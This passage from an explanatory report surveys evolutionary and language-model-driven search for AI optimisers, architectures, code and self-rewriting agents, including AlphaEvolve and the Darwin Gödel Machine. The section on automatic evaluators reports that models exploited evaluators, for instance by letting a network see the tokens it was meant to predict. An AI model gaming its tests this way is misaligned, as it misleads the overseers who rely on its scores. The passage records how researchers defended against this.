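Lion passed these tests, but its gains varied widely. It matched AdamW's image-classification accuracy with up to five times less compute, and its image-generation quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On two fairly small text collections, it trained language models up to twice as fast. The largest language experiment used models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights and a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Lion and a standard optimiser had the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, throughout that experiment's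 training. The 7.5-billion-weight model trained with Lion scored slightly better on language-understanding tests, at 61.7 against 61.3. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimisers differ less when datasets are large and high-quality.

Jean Kaddour and colleagues (2023) independently tested Lion and other supposedly faster methods in *No Train No Gain*, training two kinds of language model on fixed compute budgets. The methods' gains vanished when compared with ordinary training in which the learning rate had fully decayed by the end of the budget.

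*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) shows how short tests can shape a result. Its search also arrived at updates based on signs, which is some evidence that the idea is useful. But it tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and it shortened the optimiser's memory. The evolved optimiser's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 16 steps (a setting of 0.936), whereas AdamW's usually covers about 1,000 (0.999). A 1,000-step memory has little value in a 500-step run, so the tests did not favour keeping it.

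Architectures found in small tests may also lose their advantage in larger ones. AmoebaNet-A transferred well from tiny photographs to ImageNet, and Primer's reported savings in training compute persisted in models with up to 1.9 billion parameters. Recent searches are often designed to include larger tests, so researchers can measure how much of a gain remains.

### Architecture discovery with language models

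Language models can write a new architecture as code, rather than assembling it from a fixed list of operations. Several groups have used them to improve linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention summarizes the earlier text in a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows in proportion to the length, but the model can lose details.

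*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that improves DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture. Language models propose an architecture, write and debug its code, and analyse the results. Each parent design comes from the ten best so far, and the models also receive notes from about 100 research papers. A candidate's score combines its training loss, its test results and another language model's rating of the design.

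ASI-ARCH tested 1,773 candidate architectures at 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million weights, where 105 passed, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the kinds of test used in the search and 0.29 points on six new ones.

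The five models made these small gains while training 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and using 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. If they had given every model the same training time instead, DeltaNet would have seen at least a fifth more text than the other five.

The number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But they counted every design that beat a fixed baseline, so a search that had stopped improving could keep adding to the count by making variants of designs that already passed. The leading designs' losses and test scores were still improving late in the run, which is better evidence of continued progress. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same architecture search as part of a wider system that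 also works on training data and training algorithms.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer candidates, 63 in all, each with about 150 million weights. Their comparison was also fairer because every model had the same compute budget, so slower designs saw less text. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with instructions from a different scientific field, took turns proposing designs, and copies whose ideas had recently worked got more turns. The winner, CFDN, adds a second, simpler memory to a human design called GDN2.

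| Measure | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding facts planted in a long text | 25.8% | 29.8% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

CFDN was ahead on all three measures at the larger size. Its lead in finding planted facts shrank from four points to less than half a point, while a slight deficit on common-sense questions became a lead of nearly two points. In the quick tests used during the search, CFDN had led by 21 points at finding planted facts. Those tests used a different format, which may explain part of the larger lead there. Choosing the highest of 63 noisy scores would also exaggerate the lead.

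The computing time needed to search for image classifiers has fallen greatly. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every architecture in a family tree and chooses which branch to extend by the average score of its best descendants. The search can therefore return to an early design that looks mediocre if its descendants do well. Its best network for CIFAR-10 has 7 million weights and an error rate of 2.05%, and the search took 0.63 GPU-days. AmoebaNet-B, a smaller relative of AmoebaNet-A, has an error rate of 2.55% and took 3,150 GPU-days to find.

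Language models explain only part of this improvement, since GPUs are also much faster now. P-DARTS, which searches by gradient descent and uses no language model, had already reached 2.50% error with 0.3 GPU-days. In a more controlled test, Yu and colleagues gave each method 100 attempts with the same language model. EvoTreeNAD's networks averaged 97.25% accuracy over three runs, compared with 96.71% when the model wrote each architecture independently.

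Restricting what a language model may change can also save tests. In *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model edits a network's operations or the way they connect, but never both at once. On a task in which small networks learn to imitate a textbook search algorithm, this method trained 57 candidates and needed about 28 times fewer tests than an earlier system. The count excludes proposals whose code failed a quick check.

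### Use in frontier models

No frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is publicly known to use an architecture designed entirely by evolutionary search. This is weak evidence that none does, because the leading companies publish few details of their designs. The architectures from ASI-ARCH and the GPT-6 Astra team have been tested only in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, while large open models have hundreds of billions.

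Individual parts found by evolutionary search have spread further. Nvidia used Primer's squared ReLU in Nemotron-4 340B, an open language model released in 2024, and Google uses Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. AlphaEvolve gave Gemini a faster matrix routine but did not change its architecture.

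## Language models as the source of mutations

A random change to ordinary code usually breaks it. Deleting one bracket can stop a program from running, and swapping one variable for another can change its results. AutoML-Zero avoided this problem by using a very limited programming language. A language model can edit the code engineers use, because its training data include a lot of working code.

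In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues measured the difference. They used a small language model trained on changes programmers saved on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Each training example contained a file, the programmer's short description of a change and the change itself, so the model learned to turn a file and a description into a plausible edit.

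The test used a short function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, first by misnaming the four variables one after another and then by changing the two to a three. Each method had to fix every bug in a single mutation. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs grew. With five bugs, it failed in all 100,000 trials, while the model could still fix all five.

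If a random edit has a one-in-a-hundred chance of fixing any given bug, it has a one-in-ten-billion chance of fixing five at once. Evolution could avoid those odds by fixing one bug per round, but only if each repair raised the score. Fixing three of four misnamed variables usually wouldn't raise it, because the program would still crash. The language model repaired programs with four misnamed variables about as often as programs with one. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

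Lehman and colleagues then used the model in a MAP-Elites search for two-dimensional walking robots, each described by a Python program. The search started from one mediocre hand-written design and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model's original training data contained no such robots.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to open mathematical problems with FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They wrote most of each program by hand and let evolution change only one function. One of their problems was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line on a grid with three positions along each dimension. A fixed part of the program added points one at a time, and the evolving function determined which to try first. In each prompt,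 the model was given two earlier versions of the function, numbered 0 and 1 in order of score, and had to write version 2. The search found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

FunSearch also improved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest of four standard test sets, the new rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the common rule of choosing the tightest fit.

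### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files instead of one function. The user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to run but can be crude, and comments in it mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. In its 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind illustrates the process with a program that trains an image classifier.

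A cycle starts in the program database, which stores programs with their scores and chooses among them with a method based on MAP-Elites and islands. The database supplies a parent program and some others as inspiration. In the example, the parent's classifier has three blocks of layers and labels 86.2% of images correctly. An earlier program that reached 79.6% serves as inspiration.

The prompt sampler combines these programs and their scores with instructions for writing edits. It can add background from the user, such as equations or research papers, and randomly change some of the wording to get more varied proposals. A language model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

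The prompt then goes to a language model. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and so allows more proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but occasionally makes a much better one. In the example, the model proposes six blocks of layers instead of three and replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW. It writes each edit as the exact code to find and the code to replace it with.

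AlphaEvolve applies the edits to a copy of the parent, and the evaluator runs the result. The user can set up the tests in stages, starting with a small one, so that a program that crashes or performs badly wastes little computing time. Here the evaluator trains the new classifier and returns two measures of its quality and their average. The parent's average was 0.624, and suppose the child's is 0.65. The child enters the database with that score and can become a parent, so a later prompt may include the six-block design and its score.

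Many cycles run at once, and a single evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing. Useful changes accumulate over the cycles. One run started with a standard program that searches for faster ways to multiply small matrices. Fifteen mutations gave it a different optimiser, new sources of random noise and extra terms in its loss function. The program then found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969.

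Evolving a search program gets more out of each call to a slow and expensive language model. Georgiev and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One call to the model could therefore lead to millions of tests that each took little compute.

They also compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record, but it still cost less overall, at only a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, perhaps because the weaker model's proposals added variety.

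Advice from people also made a large difference. On one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve did much better after the researchers told it how small a solution could be, without any hint about how to build one. It also did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve*, which is open source, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

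### Results at Google and its customers

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and other jobs then cannot use them. This resembles the bin-packing problem, with two kinds of space to fill. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

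−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. If the job would take half of each, the machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the free processing capacity and 80% of the free memory, the machine scores −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. Borg therefore tends to avoid the second machine, where the job would leave plenty of processing capacity but little memory. Google DeepMind tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and then deployed it across the company. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

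An evolved rule for dividing up matrices also produced the 23% faster matrix routine that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The rule doesn't change the underlying arithmetic, so a bad rule could slow the routine but not make its results wrong. The search used half of the matrix sizes Google had collected from users, and the other half served as a held-out test. The work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

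Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also made FlashAttention, a widely used method of computing attention, up to 32.5% faster. This figure is for one configuration that Google uses to run a model on GPUs, so it does not measure any change in training time. The search edited code that a compiler had already optimised. It compared each version's outputs with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

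Another search removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, but the standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. In the white paper, Google DeepMind described the gains to its own AI development as moderate and said they took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind reported that it regularly used AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that one counterintuitive circuit design had gone directly into the new chips. The company did not say how much power or space the design saves. It gave more specific figures for some other uses, and customers have also reported figures of their own.

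| User | Task | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Deciding which data to keep in fast memory (cache replacement) | More efficient policies in two days instead of months |
| Google | Organising data in its Spanner database | 20% lower ratio of data written to data requested |
| Klarna (payments) | Training one of its largest transformer models | Twice the speed, with better model quality |
| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | Training and running models of the forces between atoms | About four times the speed |
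| Kinaxis (supply chains) | Forecasting | Over 22% better on key accuracy measures, with over 90% less running time |

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) also reports that Klarna's search tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. All of these figures come from Google or its customers, in promotional material that gives few details of the original programs. This matters because doubling a program's speed is much easier if nobody has optimised it before.

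### Evolving training recipes

The experiments in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* had public baselines and human results for comparison. Language models could propose any change to how another model trains, from a new learning rate to a new architecture. In the first round, they proposed ideas from scratch. In later rounds, they were prompted either to combine ideas that had beaten the baseline or to propose something completely different from earlier ideas. Half the prompts were for combinations at first, and that share then grew.

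The researchers ran separate searches with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Each model turned its own ideas into code, and each search tested about 500 ideas for post-training or 800 for pre-training.

| | Post-training | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | GPT-2 design, 124 million weights |
| Measure | Accuracy on mathematics problems | Time to reach a target loss on eight H100 GPUs |
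| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best evolved recipe | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human recipe | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The post-training baseline was GRPO. Sonnet found the best recipe in round two by removing two of GRPO's safeguards against unstable updates and carefully tuning the settings. The human result came from the best student in a Stanford course, who had the same training time. The 69.4% is probably slightly inflated, because the search chose the recipe by its score on the same problems. The comparison with the students is still reasonably fair, because they were also trying to raise their scores on that set.

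For pre-training, Opus changed the architecture and settings and averaged the weights from different points in training. Together, these changes cut the time by 45%, but the best human recipe was still more than nine times faster. That recipe came from a public competition in which people keep improving each other's code.

*PACEvolve* (2026) describes a search that started from heavily optimised code for the same task. The search found a better way to load the training data, improved some settings and made a few other changes, which together reduced the training time by less than 2% (from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds). The two studies used different search systems, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference between 45% and 2%.

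Most of the proposed changes ran. When the Claude models implemented their own pre-training ideas, more than 90% of those ideas produced a valid result. Success depended on the implementing model's coding skill as well as the ideas. The share of Sonnet's post-training ideas that worked fell from 84% to 42% when GPT-5 had to implement them.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether their recipes help larger models or work with other datasets. Some promising ideas failed only because the models could not implement them. Opus kept finding better recipes as its searches went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early.

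The researchers also tried to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose better mutations, using reinforcement learning to reward ideas that scored well. The average accuracy of its post-training ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but its best ideas did not improve. Among its pre-training ideas, two simple ones made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of reinforcement learning and 119 of 128 at the end. An evolutionary search can discard bad ideas and needs only an occasional very good one, so a model that proposes safer, more repetitive mutations may be worse for the search even if its average score is higher.

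### The need for an automatic evaluator

Every successful search here had an automatic evaluator that was practical to run hundreds or thousands of times. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This requirement rules out many problems in the natural sciences that require someone to do a physical experiment.

The score also has to reflect small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because it was unclear how to score a partly successful proof. Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs because it also rewarded near misses.

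An evaluator must also be hard to exploit, because selection favours any program that scores well, whatever the reason. Some of the mathematical problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at certain points, so a program could score well without solving the problem. In early versions of the pre-training experiment, models repeatedly changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the network see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers responded by having the network predict one token at a time in the final test and by fixing all of the test's settings. In the post-training experiment, they kept the test code in a separate file that the models could not change.

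People still have to design these tests. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem within a few hours. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scores that best guided the search towards valid solutions. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that the company's engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

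The time and computing power each test takes limit what a search can improve directly. Klarna's search tested a program every five minutes on average. A full training run for a frontier model takes weeks on thousands of chips, so nobody can run 6,000 of them to compare training recipes. Researchers can speed up a single routine and measure the gain exactly, as Google did for Gemini, but they have to evolve whole recipes on much smaller models.

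## How much evolution adds over random search and tuning

When an evolved program beats the code it started from, selection may explain only part of the improvement. The people who set up the search may have restricted it to designs that nearly all work, or put a useful hint in the prompt. The language model may have been able to write the winning program without seeing any earlier ones. The gain may come from better values for a few constants, which ordinary tuning would also have found. The winning program may also have scored well partly by chance.

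Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the rest the same. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing a method with random search and with random sampling, which picks one candidate at random from the search space without testing any. A good result from random sampling suggests the search space is good. If random search does as well as evolution for the same compute, the gain came from testing many candidates rather than from building new candidates out of the best ones.

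### Random search over architectures

In 2019, several groups made these comparisons for architecture search. Most of the methods tested used gradient descent or reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but they searched over cells much like NASNet's.

Earlier papers gave random search little chance because they tried only 1 to 24 random architectures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, trained hundreds of random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. They tested more than 300 architectures for predicting text and more than 700 for classifying images, using about as much compute as DARTS, which searches by gradient descent.

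| Search | Perplexity on Penn Treebank text (lower is better) | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, earlier comparison | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search, Li and Talwalkar | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning), published result | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The fairer baseline removed about six-sevenths of DARTS's lead on text and half of its lead on images. Luck also made a large difference. Li and Talwalkar tried a second kind of random search, in which all candidates shared one set of weights, and it reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than DARTS. When they repeated it with different random seeds, the result was worse, at 56.5.

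Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared three architecture search methods, ENAS, DARTS and NAO, with random sampling. On text, a random architecture had an average perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random architecture, but by less than half a percentage point.

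This was partly because people had designed the search spaces so well that almost any architecture in them worked. It was also because all three methods used weight sharing to save compute, which ranked candidates so badly that the search often favoured the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues showed this on a collection of 423,624 small networks whose true accuracy was known. With shared weights, the best architecture from ten ENAS searches had only a 7% chance of beating ten random ones. When ENAS used the true accuracies instead, the chance rose to 90%. So search can add a lot when candidates differ in quality and the evaluator ranks them correctly.

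Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared the effects of search and training. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, all of which scored between 96.2% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10. Better training techniques could add more than three points, whereas the best of eight search methods added 0.69 points over an average random architecture. One of the eight, the evolutionary method NSGA-Net, did slightly worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10 but 0.4% to 2% better on four other datasets.

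AmoebaNet's developers found that evolution beat random search, but Li and Talwalkar point out that the random search in that comparison did not stop weak candidates early to save compute. The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices being searched.

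### Simple baselines for code evolution

Language models might have changed this, since they can learn from the programs in their prompts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two baselines that leave out most components of evolutionary search. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten such rounds, it starts over. Both baselines select programs by score only at the end.

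They compared these baselines with *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that chooses parents by their scores and how many children they have, and rejects near-copies. Each method had a $20 budget and the same minimal prompt for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
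|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
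| Largest-to-smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties. AlphaEvolve's scores are only for reference, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

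The comparison is imperfect because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem and used cheaper models for some of its proposals, while the baselines always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. But one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with its runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings because the defaults did worse. The results show that ShinkaEvolve's extra mechanisms had no clear advantage at this budget, though they don't show that the baselines are better.

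Hints in the prompt mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system reached its published result in all three attempts with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. A developer who writes a prompt around one system's typical mistakes can therefore make that system look better than its rivals without improving the search.

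Changing the problem's formulation helped even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (the function broken down into waves) can both stop being negative. The best earlier bound was 0.3523, and every method in the table improved it to 0.3521 by adjusting the weights of the same four standard curves. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the gain from search alone. None of the systems could have made the change themselves because the formulation they were given was fixed.

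The baselines also did well on practical tasks. On ten difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two.

### Evolved harnesses and majority voting

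Gideoni and colleagues also compared harnesses that help a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an earlier system called ADAS each searched for a harness using the 2024 questions. The alternative to searching was a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used.

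Every harness from these searches did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two years, compared with about 5% for the vote, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. Each search had scored its harnesses on 30 questions, three times each, so luck could affect the scores a lot. Retesting the top fifth of the harnesses more often, without changing how the search produced them, helped independent sampling pick one that performed about as well as a vote among ten answers.

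### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the programs produced during the search. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs used four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, and five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems.

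In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, an edit changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, another restored the old line a few rounds later, and the search then deleted and restored it again. The 30% may overstate how much working code came back. According to the main text, the figure counts only exact copies, but according to an appendix, it also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing.

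The most common edits changed constants. Edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times as high as those of other edits. The best final program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. Most of the 100 rounds therefore went into branches that did not lead to the best program, although nobody could have known in advance which branches would.

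### The tuning gap

Pelleriti and colleagues then measured how much of the gain plain tuning could reproduce. They took a program from the middle of a run and kept its structure, meaning everything except its adjustable constants. A language model picked up to eight constants and a range for each, and Bayesian optimisation tried 24 combinations of values. They define the tuning gap as

Δ = (best score of the whole evolutionary run) − (best score from tuning the earlier program)

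A large positive gap suggests the run made structural improvements that tuning could not replace. A gap of zero or less means tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as continuing to evolve it. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a very small triangle, evolution reached 0.521. Tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886, so the gap was −0.365.

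Tuning matched or beat the run's final best score on 13 of 15 intermediate programs. In a wider set of 36, it improved the program's own score in 22 cases, left it unchanged in eight and lowered it in six.

These results suggest that late rounds of evolution on mathematical tasks often achieve what a tuning program could achieve more efficiently. They don't show that tuning could replace the whole search, because evolution had already produced the programs that Pelleriti and colleagues tuned. The constants could include the number of steps or restarts a program performs, so some of the gain may have come from using more compute. With only 24 trials, though, tuning may have missed better values, in which case the true gap would be even smaller.

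### Overfitting to public scores

The contest problems in EvoTrace have public tests, whose results guide the search, and private tests, which are held out from it. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. They counted nine runs that improved on both sets of tests, nine that improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 that did not change on the private tests.

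Most of the losses on the private tests were small, but three exceeded 200 points on the contest site's rating scale. On one problem, the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. A rising public score was therefore poor evidence that a program would do better on new cases.

### Evidence that building on earlier results helps

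Unlike independent sampling, sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs. It did much better than independent sampling in the machine-learning competitions and clearly better on the Heilbronn and circle-packing problems. Building on earlier programs can therefore help even when they aren't selected by score.

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while the three methods with $20 budgets reached 402 to 438. *MLEvolve* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system, reports 592. A language model often writes out an arrangement from scratch at first, so a search that keeps extending good arrangements should have an advantage here. But differences in budget and expert advice could also explain much of AlphaEvolve's lead.

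Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve more directly with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. On kissing numbers and faster matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse when it kept returning to the starting program instead of building on later ones. It also did worse without background information in its prompts or with only a small language model, so evolution was one of several components that mattered.

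Developers of other systems report similar results:

- In *ShinkaEvolve*'s own tests, choosing parents by score and number of children beat always returning to the starting program. It also beat always editing the best program so far, which improved quickly and then stalled.
- In *CodeEvolve*, a simpler form of evolution needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same packing of 26 circles.
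- Replacing *MLEvolve*'s search method with a standard tree search lowered its medal rate in 22 machine-learning competitions from 82% to 68%, equivalent to three fewer medals.

Developers have more reason to tune the full system than the reduced versions, so these differences may be exaggerated. Still, the results make it likely that selection and inheritance matter at least sometimes.

Small budgets may also hide the advantage of a long search. Independent sampling can find easy solutions quickly, while evolution may need many rounds to accumulate improvements. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the best result with $20 was 0.8955, but other systems have scored higher. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports 0.9469 for a system that also trains its language model during the search, with programs that ran for at most 350 seconds. Georgiev and colleagues reached 0.9610 with AlphaEvolve, using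 programs that often ran for hours.

Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were at least as large as those usual in such comparisons, such as the roughly $12 spent on ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing run. They also cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving theorems and found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. That weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because repeated attempts may help more in proving theorems than in other tasks. Nobody in these studies tested simple sampling with a budget as large as that of AlphaEvolve's longest searches on the same problems.

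### Extrapolating from headline results

Anyone who bases a forecast on an impressive result assumes that whatever produced the gain can produce more. Tuning stops helping once the constants are close to their best values for a given structure. A gain from a lucky test disappears when someone repeats the test. A better formulation can improve every method's results, as it did for the uncertainty inequality, but a longer search won't find the next formulation if people have to design it.

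A better language model can improve independent sampling as well as evolution, so AI systems could improve AI systems quickly even if selection adds little. The forecast would then depend more on progress in models and evaluators than on the number of rounds in a search.

Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search method by how many times more compute random search would need to match it. This multiple varies with the task. It was about five for AutoML-Zero's evolution on its simplest task, while ShinkaEvolve had no consistent lead over simple sampling in the $20 tests. Google DeepMind has not published such a figure for the search that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving reflects the language model, the evaluator and the engineers' choices as well as evolution, so it gives little indication of how much a search ten times as long would save.

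## Agents that rewrite their own code

In most of the searches described so far, people write the code that runs the search, and that code stays the same throughout. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

While the machine does its ordinary work, its proof searcher looks for proofs that justify rewriting its code. The searcher reasons from axioms about the machine and its surroundings, and from a utility function that defines what counts as doing well. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the machine must prove before a rewrite that switching to the new code now has higher utility than letting the searcher continue and perhaps find a better rewrite later. If the axioms are true, a rewrite that meets this condition is the best choice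 available. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the machine can also rewrite the proof searcher, since it is code too.

Real AI systems are too complicated for such proofs. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with a harness for writing software. A tool for running tests seems likely to help it, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the same tool can confuse a model that works differently, and nobody can derive the effect from axioms. It is much easier to add the tool, run the agent on some tasks and count how many it solves. Testing doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement, because the rewrite can score well by luck or suit only the tasks in the test.

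### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built a system that relies on testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system evaluates agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real open-source Python projects. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
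2. Have a language model read the logs of the parent's attempts at the tasks and propose one new feature.
3. Give the parent this proposal as a programming task, so that it adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

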